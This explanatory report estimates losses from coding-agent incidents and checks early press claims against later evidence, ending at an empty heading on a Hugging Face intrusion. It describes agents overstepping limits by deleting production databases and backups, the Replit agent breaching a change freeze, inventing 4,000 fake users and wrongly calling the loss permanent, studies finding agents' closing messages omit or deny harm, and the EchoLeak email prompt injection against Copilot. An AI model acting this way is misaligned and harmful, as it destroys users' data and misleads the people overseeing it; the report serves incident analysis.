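# Measuring harm from AI coding-agent incidents and the reliability of early incident reports

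## What is a coding-agent incident, and what must be known to measure its harm?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands on real computer systems, with limited human approval. Software developers use coding agents to fix bugs, write tests and change the settings of live services. A coding-agent incident is an event in which an agent does damage, such as deleting a company's data, taking a service offline or running up a large bill. These incidents happen occasionally, and the public hears of them from the victim or from a news story. Measuring the harm means working out what the people affected lost in data, working time and money, and how much of that loss the agent caused. Engineers need this information to prevent a repeat and insurers need it to price the risk, but the first public accounts do not always include it.

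### What an agent can reach

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows how these programs work. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the program gathers context, acts, and checks the result. When a developer types "fix the failing tests", it runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. It can chain dozens of actions this way. It can also run any command that the developer could run from the same terminal, including one that connects to a database and empties it.

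The developer does not have to approve each of the agent's steps. In recent versions, the default mode uses a classifier, an automatic check that reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the developer. A stricter mode asks before file edits and commands. Experienced users shift towards automatic approval, and the top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a time, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a summary of an Anthropic study of millions of interactions.

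Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can undo a bad edit. Anthropic warns that actions on remote systems, such as databases, deployments and APIs (the interfaces through which one program sends commands to another), cannot be undone this way. How much damage these actions do depends on how the developer's company has set up its systems.

To measure the harm, it matters most to know which credentials the agent held. A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission, and an agent that holds one can do whatever it allows, regardless of the assigned task. The harm also depends on whether the credential gives access to production, meaning the live system and data that customers use, or only to a test copy. If the agent deletes a test copy, the company only has to spend time building another. If it deletes production data,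 the loss depends on how recent the backups are and whether the same credential can delete them too. A company that can restore a backup from the night before loses a day's changes and the hours spent restoring, but a company with no backup may lose everything.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had an incident of this kind on 24 April 2026. According to one of the first accounts, Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. It used a root API token, a key with the widest powers, and deleted the production database with a single command. Another early account, Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, reported that the same call also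 removed the volume-level backups kept by the cloud host, Railway, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

### Incident, hazard, near miss

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets policy standards, has published definitions for events of this sort. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event or circumstance, or a series of events, in which harm results "directly or indirectly" from an AI system: from the way people developed it, from the way they used it, or from a malfunction. Four kinds of harm count:

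- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A wiped customer database normally belongs under the last heading, because Perset and Aranda count financial harm and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. The definition also covers harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", so if a developer copies a faulty command from an agent and runs it by hand, the result is still an AI incident.

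An AI hazard has the same definition except that the event or circumstance *could plausibly* lead to one of those harms. An access key with full permissions is a hazard if it is in a file that an agent will read, even before anything has happened. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, also count as hazards. A near miss occurs, for example, when an agent sends a delete command to the production database and the database rejects it because the agent's key permits only reading.

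A serious AI incident involves the same kinds of harm to a higher degree: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition sets no threshold in money or hours. Perset and Aranda say the judgement depends heavily on context and leave it to each jurisdiction. They also allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one. Some laws set their own thresholds.

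*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It defines a hazard as a condition of the system. Exposure to the outside world turns a hazard into a "situation", which can lead to either a near miss or a harm event, and both count as incidents. The refused delete command is therefore an incident under this scheme but a hazard under the OECD's, so the two schemes will give different incident totals for the same month's events. The OECD's definition is more useful for measuring harm because it excludes near misses, which may teach engineers as much as a disaster but cause no loss to measure.

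### Harm done and harm shown to be possible

Two research collections from 2026 supply much of the evidence on agent incidents. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026, each with a source and a word-for-word quotation from it. They disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells agent-security products. The other collection, ROGUE-AI, comes from Texas A&M University. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) gathered 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They rebuilt 96 of them as offline experiments that test current models in the same situation with and without the reported cause.

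Both collections include many events in which nobody lost anything. Wang and colleagues count an event if an agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, and they include researchers' demonstrations on products already on sale. Kumar and colleagues also include demonstrations, but give each record a field for realized harm, which is true only when a real party suffered a real consequence. An attack that researchers show to be feasible, even against a live product, counts as a *demonstrated capability*.

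EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the standard example of the second kind. Copilot is an office assistant, not a coding agent, and can read a user's email and files. The security startup Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending one email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes the attack. The email looks innocent but contains hidden instructions. When Copilot reads it along with the rest of the mailbox, it follows the instructions, pulls sensitive data out of internal files, and conceals where the instructions came from. The victim never has to click on anything. Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft. A first attempt at a fix came in April, further problems turned up in May, and Aim published its findings in June, once the fix was complete. Microsoft told Goldman that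 its customers were unaffected.

In the official vulnerability record for EchoLeak, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 ("high"). In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation. These entries are consistent because the scores describe what an attacker could have done, while CISA's field concerns whether anyone was known to be doing it. A harm estimate based on the scores would therefore include a large loss that no one is known to have suffered.

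The word "known" matters in that sentence because CISA made its entry three days after publication, and Microsoft, which was best placed to search for victims, also had the most reason to hope there were none. Kumar and colleagues therefore base their label on the absence of any *documented* customer harm. They contrast EchoLeak with an incident one month later that they label as realized, in which a coding agent on the software-building platform Replit deleted a live production database.

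The registry has separate fields for whether harm occurred and how the event came to light. A real attack can fail and hurt nobody, whereas Kumar and colleagues label one research demonstration as realized harm. In that demonstration, code under an attacker's control ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

### What happened, what it cost, what caused it

Once somebody has suffered a real loss, three questions remain, and an account can be wrong about any one of them while being right about the others. In an invented example, a small online shop goes down at two o'clock on a Tuesday while a coding agent is working on its website. That evening the owner posts that the orders table (the part of the database that lists purchases) is gone, that six hours offline cost the shop $5,000 in sales, and that the agent did it.

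Perhaps the table is gone and the agent's log contains the delete command, but most of Tuesday's customers came back and bought on Wednesday, so the shop lost closer to $1,000. The owner was right about what happened and what caused it, but overestimated the loss.

Or the table is deleted and the sales are lost while the agent is changing the colour of a button, but the command came from a clean-up script that a contractor had scheduled the year before.

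Alternatively, the agent may have deleted nothing. It may have changed a setting so that the website looked for its orders in an empty test database, and the shop stayed shut for six hours while the owner searched for a table that was still in place. In that case, the $5,000 figure is right and the agent is to blame, but the claim that it deleted the table is wrong.

Investigators can establish what happened from the state of the database and its logs. To estimate the cost, they need sales figures, hours of work, and an estimate of normal daily revenue. To determine the cause, they need the record of who or what issued the command, and must then judge whether the loss would have happened anyway. The presence of an AI system does not by itself establish that it caused the loss. Kumar and colleagues separate cases in which the agent acted from those in which the AI system was the target and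 those in which a person acted on what the system had written.

### Who gives the account, and what they can see

Usually, several parties each know part of what happened in an incident. Wei and Heim cite an older example, collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports in the federal database and added information to another 7% that others had filed. A coding-agent incident has fewer witnesses, but none of them sees all of it either.

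An agent can also explain what happened, but it composes its explanation of a deletion from the instructions, commands and output in the session. That text doesn't include the customers' losses or any copy that the cloud host may still hold. In a long session some of the text is missing too, because Claude Code condenses older conversation when space runs short, and Anthropic notes that detailed early instructions may be lost. Wang and colleagues checked agents' closing messages against the actual state of the system in their rebuilt incidents. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. The session log is much better evidence, because Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the developer's machine, but outsiders can see that file only if the developer shares it.

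Victims know things that nobody else does, such as which customers called, what the staff did all weekend and what the business could not do. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote one day after the deletion, describes customers who could not operate without his software and reproduces what he called the agent's "written confession". But a victim cannot look inside the host's storage, so may not know on the first day whether the data can be recovered. Crane was also in a dispute with his suppliers, and in the post he accuses a whole industry of marketing AI safety faster than it delivers it. His account may still be accurate, but the dispute is a reason to look for a second source.

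Early press stories seldom provide independent evidence. The articles in Computing and Hackread both rest on Crane's account, so they don't corroborate it. A reporter who obtains logs or a reply from the other side adds new evidence.

The vendor may be several companies. In the PocketOS incident, one company made the model, another made the agent, and a third ran the servers. Each can read its own logs, but only the company running the servers can tell whether deleted storage still exists. These companies can't see the customer's lost sales, and they have reputations to protect.

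The fullest account is usually the post-mortem, which engineers write after service is restored and which gives a timeline, a cause and a list of repairs. These engineers have the logs and can question the people involved, but they work for the company whose conduct is at issue, and that company decides what, if anything, to publish. To establish the cause, an investigator would first want the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation, and the output that the agent received just before the harmful step. Wang and colleagues found that reports of all kinds seldom include these details.

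The last source is the entry in an incident database, whose author normally sees only what others have published. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves that a source made a claim but does not validate every detail of it. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a language model writes each entry's title, summary, type of harm and severity from three news articles when the event enters the database, and that the OECD does not independently verify the information. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates from three days after the deletion. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss".

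## How is the damage from a single incident estimated?

An investigator lists every kind of cost the incident caused, puts a figure or a range on each, adds them up, and subtracts whatever the victim got back. This gives an insurer the amount it needs, which a phrase like "significant data loss" does not. Deciding which costs to include is harder than the arithmetic, and so is finding figures that the victim may never have written down.

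### The parts of a loss

Eight kinds of cost cover most coding-agent incidents:

- D, missing data. Its value is the cost of recreating it or, if nobody can recreate it, what its users would have paid to keep it.
- T, downtime: the earnings that the victim misses while the service is off.
- S, staff time: the hours that people spend finding the fault, repairing it and answering customers, multiplied by what an hour costs.
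- V, extra vendor fees, such as emergency support from a cloud company.
- C, compensation to customers, including penalties under contracts.
- P, the cost of disclosing private data: legal advice, notices to the people affected, fines.
- B, runaway computing bills: charges beyond what the work should have cost.
- U, losses to the victim's customers.

The victim's own loss is then:

Gross loss = D + T + S + V + C + P + B

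Net loss = gross loss − (R + F + I + L)

Here R is the value of data that somebody later restores, F is refunds from vendors, I is insurance payments, and L is sales that were only delayed.

Both lines exclude U because it falls on other people, though it can be the largest item. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) notes that the car rental firms also had gaps in their data after the PocketOS deletion. Adding U to the victim's gross loss would count some money twice. Suppose a rental firm loses $2,000 in bookings and its software supplier pays it $500 in compensation. The rental firm is down $1,500 and the supplier $500, for a total loss of $2,000. Adding the compensation to the lost bookings would give $2,500.

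To estimate the total loss to everyone, the investigator adds U and leaves out C, F, I and any fines, because these payments only move money from one party to another. An insurance payment, for example, compensates the victim at the insurer's expense. Restoring data does reduce the total loss, because nobody has lost the data once it is back.

### Compared with what?

Each term in the formula is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the incident. Economists call what would have happened the counterfactual baseline. Nobody can observe it, so the investigator estimates it from ordinary days.

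Suppose the invented online shop, which missed $5,000 of sales during the outage, normally sells $12,000 worth of goods on a Wednesday but sold $16,000 this week. The extra $4,000 came from missed sales that were made a day late, which reduces the loss to about $1,000. In the formula, T is $5,000 and L is $4,000.

Even $1,000 is too high, because the shop still has the unsold goods. If they cost the shop $600 and it can sell them another day, the owner is $400 worse off.

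The right period to compare depends on the business. A café that cannot take lunch orders does not make up those sales the next day. A subscription service may lose no revenue during an outage but lose customers at the next renewal. An investigator who looks at too short a period will count delayed sales as lost, but over too long a period, ordinary variation hides the effect of the incident.

Staff time also needs a baseline. A company pays a salaried engineer whether or not there is an incident, so a weekday of repair work requires no extra cash, but the company loses the work the engineer would otherwise have finished. Overtime and contractors do require extra cash. An estimate can count only the extra cash or also include the value of the lost work. Both methods are defensible, but they can give very different totals, so an estimate should state which one it uses.

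### DataTalks.Club, before and after the restore

DataTalks.Club offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to set up another website on the same cloud account as the course platform. The agent used Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what exists. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that the agent unpacked an archive from his old computer, replacing the current state file with one that listed the live course platform. It then ran the command that destroys everything listed in the state file.

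The database was lost at about 11 p.m., along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automatic backups disappeared too. Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his support plan with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which added about 10% to his bill. At about 12:30 a.m. AWS confirmed that it still had a copy that he could not see. The platform was back at about 10 p.m. the next day, with 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers. Grigorev says the wait was exactly 24 hours, but his timeline shows about 23.

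Grigorev gives no figure for the loss. His post has some of the inputs for an estimate, and the interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* adds that he runs the platform alone, that the courses are free, and that more than 100,000 people have signed up over the years. Neither source gives his AWS bill, the value of his time or the number of people taking a course that week, so the table below rests largely on assumptions. It estimates the combined loss to him and his learners, first as it looked around midnight, when the records seemed gone, and then after the restore.

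| Part of the loss | Inputs | Records seem gone | Records restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of past courses | 10,000–40,000 people (assumed), $1–$5 each (assumed) | $10,000–$200,000 | $0 |
| Homework in the current course | Before: 500–2,000 learners (assumed) redo 1–3 hours of work (assumed). After: 0–200 learners (assumed) redo 1 hour (assumed). $20 an hour (assumed) | $10,000–$120,000 | $0–$4,000 |
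| Delay to current learners | 500–2,000 learners (assumed), 0–30 minutes wasted (assumed), $20 an hour (assumed) | $0–$20,000 | $0–$20,000 |
| Grigorev's time | Before: 40–120 hours (assumed). After: 6–16 hours (assumed). $50–$150 an hour (assumed) | $2,000–$18,000 | $300–$2,400 |
| AWS support | 10% (reported) of a $300–$1,500 monthly bill (assumed), for 1–12 months (assumed) | $30–$1,800 | $30–$1,800 |
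| Course fees | Free courses (reported) | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | about $22,000–$360,000 | about $300–$28,000 |

The two ranges barely overlap, mainly because AWS had kept a copy, which Grigorev could not have known at midnight. In the formula, the restored records enter as R and cancel almost all of D. The forecast 40 to 120 hours of rebuilding drop out because nobody worked them.

The support fee is one of several debatable choices in the table. Grigorev bought the upgrade to get his data back, so at least the first month's fee is a cost of the incident. If he keeps the upgrade for years because he now prefers faster support, the later months are an ordinary purchase. The table counts the fee for one year, which is an arbitrary limit.

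He also spent part of the Friday on protections against a repeat: backups stored separately, locks against deletion, and a nightly job that rebuilds the database from a backup to check that the backup works. The table excludes these hours because the work improves the platform and would have been sensible even if the agent had never touched the database.

The estimate for homework lost after the restore is $0–$4,000 because it is unclear from Grigorev's account whether any was lost. AWS made automatic backups at 2 a.m., and the deletion came 21 hours later. If AWS restored that morning's copy, the answers that learners submitted on Thursday could be missing. Grigorev reports that all homework assignments were visible afterwards, which supports the $0 end of the range, but he does not mention checking the last day's submissions.

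The row count is the most precise number in the post, but it is almost useless for estimating the damage. A row probably holds one learner's answer to one question, and losing nearly two million of them could be a large loss or a small one, depending on who still needed the answers. While he waited, Grigorev was already working out a recovery plan for the course then running, but he wrote that the loss would have been permanent for the older courses.

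### When some of the data does not come back

In late July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5, working as a coding agent, had wiped the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) retells the post in detail in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. Prisma tests structural changes in a scratch database, which it empties first. The agent gave it the live database's address as the scratch address, so Prisma emptied the live database.

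The reset deleted the data in all 22 tables, including nearly 130 records of software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, the user accounts, the reviews and the "likes". Prisma then rebuilt the table structure from outdated files that did not describe the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two were not recreated.

The developer recovered part of this from backups and data that survived elsewhere. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page records that the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. According to *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), from the security vendor Secure.com, the recovery worked only because the data happened to be the kind people could recreate. All three accounts are based on what the developer reported, and none lists what stayed lost.

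Recreating the catalogue would cost about $1,300 to $11,000, assuming that each of the roughly 150 tool records and comparisons takes 10 to 30 minutes to enter again. That is 25 to 75 hours of work at the $50 to $150 an hour assumed for Grigorev. Any records recovered from backups would lower the cost.

This method fails for the reviews. The developer can re-enter a software tool's name, but only the original reviewers can rewrite their reviews, and most won't. If the backups did not include the reviews, they are permanently lost, and an estimate based only on receipts and hours would value that loss at zero. It is better to list the reviews separately as lost, with a count if one exists, and leave the price blank.

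In small projects, the damage is often almost entirely one person's unpaid time. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer describes finding a whole database wiped after Antigravity, Google's coding tool, tried to reset an administrator's password. The developer called the impact manageable because the app was still in testing and had only a few active clients, but had to recover the information by hand.

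### Amazon's $1.8 million

A case at Amazon shows why a runaway computing bill may be no easier to measure than a deleted database, even though the bill is already in dollars. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported on internal figures for AI projects that had gone far over budget. The largest used Anthropic's Claude to match author records with product listings in Amazon's shop. According to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, the job ran 860% over budget, nobody noticed for five months, and the deployment failed. Two other projects overspent by about $541,000 and $134,000.

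It isn't clear whether the $1.8 million is the total spent or the amount over budget. The Next Web presents it as the total. If so, the budget was about $188,000 and the overrun about $1.6 million, since the total was 9.6 times the budget. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* also describes the figure as the overrun. On that reading, the budget was about $209,000 and the total about $2 million.

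Whether any of this counts as incident damage depends on the baseline. Company projects often fail, and Amazon had agreed to risk the budgeted amount on this one. It would have spent that amount even if the job had stopped on schedule without producing anything useful, so that part is the ordinary cost of a failed project.

The overrun is a better candidate. The Next Web points out that faulty conventional code tends to crash, whereas a badly configured AI job keeps running and adds to the bill. It might send the same request repeatedly, or process the entire catalogue instead of a sample. If something like this happened, the extra $1.6 to $1.8 million is a loss from a malfunction. OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects* gives this view some support. It attributes the overruns to deployment mistakes and a lack of spending controls, and reports that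 engineers called the spending "unplanned".

But The Next Web also blames the choice of an expensive model where a cheaper one would have done. If Amazon's staff chose that model knowingly and misjudged how much text it would have to process, the system worked as they had set it up and the budget was wrong. That would be poor planning rather than an incident, since otherwise every bad forecast would count as an incident. No published account describes the mistake precisely enough to show whether this is what happened.

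The case may also not belong with coding-agent incidents, because the reports describe a model that compared records and none mentions an agent that wrote code and ran commands. The most reasonable treatment is to record an overrun of $1.6 to $1.8 million as a possible AI incident, leave out the original budget, and exclude the case from any total for coding agents unless it turns out that an agent set up the job.

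### Rules that banks already follow

Financial regulators have had to standardise this arithmetic, because a supervisor cannot compare two banks that count their losses differently. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, requires financial firms other than the very smallest to estimate, when their supervisor asks, what major computer incidents cost them in a year. An EU regulation of 2024 sets out which costs count, in a passage that Springflod's *Article 7 Economic impact* reproduces. There are eight types:

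- stolen funds or assets for which the firm is liable;
- replacing or moving software, hardware or infrastructure;
- staff costs, including overtime and extra recruitment;
- fees for breaking contracts;
- redress and compensation to customers;
- forgone revenue;
- internal and external communication;
- advice, including lawyers, forensic specialists and repair services.

Firms must leave out day-to-day business costs, such as general maintenance and insurance premiums. They must also leave out upgrades and improvements made after the incident, just as the DataTalks.Club table left out Grigorev's new backups. If a firm cannot determine an actual amount, it must estimate one rather than leave the figure blank.

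The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Guidelines on the estimation of aggregated annual costs and losses* (2024) explain how to combine these figures. A firm estimates the gross cost and the financial recoveries of each major incident separately, then totals each across incidents. It must also submit the breakdown by incident, since the annual total alone might not reveal a single disaster among many small problems.

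An earlier draft also asked for net figures. The authorities dropped them after a consultation that drew seventy responses, because supervisors can subtract recoveries from gross losses themselves. Keeping the two separate also lets engineers see from the gross figure whether a net loss of €10,000 came from a minor fault or from a €5 million failure mostly covered by insurance.

Costs often change after the year has closed. Under the guidelines, the firm leaves the old report as it is and enters the change in the report for the year in which it makes the adjustment, under the same incident reference code. Suppose a bank reports a gross cost of €400,000 for an incident in 2026. In 2027 a further legal bill of €30,000 arrives and the insurer pays €150,000. The 2027 report lists the incident again, with €30,000 under gross costs and €150,000 under recoveries. Anyone who adds the two years gets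 a gross cost of €430,000 and a net cost of €280,000, and can see when each part became known. One respondent wanted to limit adjustments to incidents from the previous year, arguing that tracking older ones is a burden. The authorities refused because one of the report's main purposes was to track how costs develop over time.

These rules do not apply to Grigorev's free course platform, but if they did, learners' wasted time would not count, because he paid no compensation for it. His own night's work probably would not count either, because he pays himself no overtime. His gross cost would be little more than the support fee. The figure would have been almost the same if AWS had not found the copy, because none of the eight types covers the permanent loss of records. The rules measure what an incident costs a firm, which is what a bank supervisor needs to know but is much narrower than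 harm.

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) covers more kinds of loss. Companies use it to forecast how often a security problem will occur and how much it will cost, but its categories work equally well for losses that have already happened. O'Reilly's *FAIR Terminology* lists six forms of loss: productivity, response, replacement, competitive advantage, fines and judgments, and reputation. Downtime falls under productivity, emergency support under response, and re-entering deleted records under replacement. Van Haren's *The Open FAIR Body of Knowledge* also separates lost revenue from lost employee output, which helps when an outage stops sales but employees keep working, or the reverse.

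FAIR also distinguishes primary loss, which comes directly from the event, from secondary loss, which arises when outsiders such as customers and regulators react to it. Secondary losses usually come later and are harder to foresee, so an estimate from the first week may have the repair bill nearly right but omit the sales lost when customers leave months later. Reputational damage costs a company money mainly through lost sales, so an analyst who enters lost sales under productivity and then adds a sum under reputation may count the same loss twice.

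### Stating a range when inputs are missing

Most public accounts of coding-agent incidents lack at least one input that the formula needs. The simplest remedy, used in the DataTalks.Club table, is to give each unknown a low and a high value and carry both through to the total. The resulting range reflects the uncertainty but is too wide, because it allows for every input being at its extreme at once.

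Risk analysts narrow the range by treating each input as a spread of possible values. The Open Group's *O-RA Standard*, which sets out how to do a FAIR analysis, has the analyst choose a probability distribution (how likely each value is) for an estimate. A computer can then draw a random value for every input, calculate the total, and repeat this thousands of times.

The cost of Grigorev's time after the restore can be calculated without a computer simulation. Assuming 6 to 16 hours of work at $50 to $150 an hour, the cost is between $300 and $2,400. If every value within each range is equally likely and the hours are independent of the rate, there is a 90% chance that the cost is between about $490 and $1,930. This narrower range is useful, but it depends on the two original ranges being right. A simulation would not reveal an error in them, such as if Grigorev had worked for 30 hours.

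It is often more useful to find out which input causes most of the uncertainty. The DataTalks.Club estimate after the restore has a range about $28,000 wide, and $20,000 of that comes from the delay to current learners. A better figure for the AWS bill would barely narrow the range, but a count of the people who tried to use the platform that Friday would narrow it a great deal, and the platform's records might supply that count. When the data still seemed lost, more than half of the width came from the value of old course records, at $1 to $5 a person. No log contains that value, because it is a judgement about what the records were worth to people.

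An estimate should carry a date, since the estimate for the same incident was up to $360,000 at midnight and at most $28,000 a day later. It should also use round numbers. The table's lower total before the restore is exactly $22,030, but the inputs are not precise enough to justify reporting it that way. Unknown costs should be marked as unknown. If an investigator enters zero for customers' losses because no customer has spoken publicly, later readers will assume that somebody checked.

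### What money leaves out

Amazon's three overruns total about $2.5 million, or roughly 0.004% of the company's monthly sales. A loss of $5,000 could close a small shop. Amazon's case ranks far above the shop's by dollar total, so it helps to record the victim's size or income beside the amount.

Dollar estimates also work poorly for free services. DataTalks.Club charges its learners nothing, so a day's outage costs it no sales, however many people had set that day aside for coursework. The table therefore uses an invented price of $20 for each hour of their time. At $10 an hour, the upper limit after the restore would fall from about $28,000 to $16,000, even though the learners would have wasted the same number of hours.

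Some harms have no sensible price. When private data leaks, the company can add up its legal fees, but those fees are a poor measure of the harm to a person whose medical history is now public. For harms of this kind, an investigator can report the financial cost alongside how many people and hours were involved, which records were affected, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

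## Was the damage as large as first reported?

In two widely reported incidents, a coding agent deleted a company's production database, and the first accounts described the data as gone, but the company recovered it within days. Grigorev's course records were recovered in much the same way. After an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, most of the published numbers rose over the following six weeks. To judge such claims, a reader needs to know who made each one, what evidence they had, and how long it took someone to correct it.

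### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business software companies. In July 2025 he was building a web app on Replit, a platform whose coding agent writes programs from users' instructions and helps put them online. On Friday 18 July, his ninth day with the tool, he posted on X that the agent had deleted his production database during a freeze, when he had forbidden any changes.

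The agent told Lemkin that the loss was permanent, that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases, and that no earlier version of the data survived. These claims stood for about a day, until he tried the rollback anyway and got the data back. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces his posts, dates the news of both the deletion and the recovery to 18 July. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) dates the recovery post to 19 July, perhaps because of a difference in time zones.

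The agent's claim that a rollback could not restore the database had little basis. On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents and that users could restore a whole project with one click. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew about AI systems, he would have challenged the agent.

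The false claim that the deletion could not be reversed continued to appear after it was corrected. A story in Analytics India Magazine repeats it, even though the story also covers the changes that Masad announced on 20 July.

The reported figures for the size of the loss also vary, but they all come from the agent's own count of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. Fortune rounded this to more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Gizmodo to over 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. None of the stories cites a second count. The figures are for entries in a database of business contacts, so they do not mean that 1,200 executives lost anything.

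The figure of 4,000 refers to fictional people the agent invented, not to records it deleted. Lemkin described the database of invented people in a LinkedIn video about the agent's other errors. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) puts both events in one headline, so a hurried reader could mistake the 4,000 for victims of the deletion.

The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been using Replit for only nine days. He may have spent longer collecting the contacts, but he can't have spent months on the app. Gizmodo made another error in its headline, where it reported the loss of the company's "codebase", meaning its program, although the article describes a database.

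The rollback may also have erased some of Lemkin's work. According to Replit's guide, a rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including edits to the program. Lemkin had rewritten the app's main pages on the day of the deletion, and he did not mention in his post about the recovery whether he had to redo them. Masad promised him a refund, but neither man estimated any hours lost.

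### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS case took longer to resolve, and more people had a part in it:

- **Friday 24 April.** The agent deletes the database in the afternoon. Within ten minutes, Crane alerts Jake Cooper, the chief executive of the cloud host Railway, in a public post.
- **Saturday 25 April.** Crane publishes his long account, more than 30 hours after the deletion. He reports that the database and its backups are gone, that his newest usable backup is three months old, and that Railway still cannot tell him whether it can recover anything. For the loss of the backups, he relies on Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a storage volume deletes them too.
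- **Monday 27 April.** Crane posts that Cooper has told him Railway has recovered the data.
- **Wednesday 29 April.** Railway gives its own version. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the customer is back up with all of its data.

The claim that the data was lost therefore stood for two days after Crane published it. His post was more careful about recovery than some of the coverage, saying only that he had no answer from Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) also reported the missing answer, but referred to the database's "irretrievable destruction". When the data came back, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full".

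The evidence that a recovery took place is good. Railway had a strong incentive to announce one, but Crane also confirmed it, even though he was angry with Railway and had already contacted lawyers. The claim that the recovery was complete comes only from Railway.

Three figures from this incident appear to contradict one another:

Computing and the OECD's entry both put the outage at 30 hours, and Particle News puts it at "30-plus" hours. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer about recovery. By then he had already loaded the three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The complete outage was therefore shorter than the press figure, by an unknown amount. Customers were without recent records for more than 30 hours, since the deletion was on Friday afternoon and Crane announced the recovery on Monday.

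SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, a summary of a story in The Register, reports that Cooper's team restored the data within an hour. Crane was still waiting 30 hours after the deletion, so that hour must have started later, probably when Cooper's team took up the problem. The hour is the right figure for estimating Railway's labour, but the car rental firms were affected for the whole weekend.

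The newest backup that Crane could reach was three months old. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab does not give the age of the copy that Railway used, but it must have been recent if the customer got everything back. An investigator writing on the Saturday would have counted three months of reservations as lost, but by the Wednesday the right number was close to zero.

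Recovering the data did not undo the weekend's disruption. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He also expected weeks of work on customer accounts, because the payment company Stripe was still charging newer customers who were missing from the old copy of the database. The recovery presumably removed most of that work but added a smaller job, merging the weekend's new bookings into the recovered data. None of the reports gives the hours for either job.

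Errors about the incident were still appearing months later. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, published in September, Smith (2026) writes that the agent found an AWS key, deleted the database, and then tracked down the backups. Crane and Railway agree that the credential was a Railway token, which Crane had created for managing web addresses. They also agree that the agent made a single deletion call, so it did not go looking for the backups afterward. Smith does not mention that Railway recovered the data, although Railway's account had been public for more than four months.

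Smith's error about the credential matters because a reader who believes it might replace some AWS keys, which would have done nothing for PocketOS. Smith's article centers on an interview with the head of a company that sells credential security, and it describes how that company's product would have stopped the deletion request before it reached AWS, but the request never went to AWS.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

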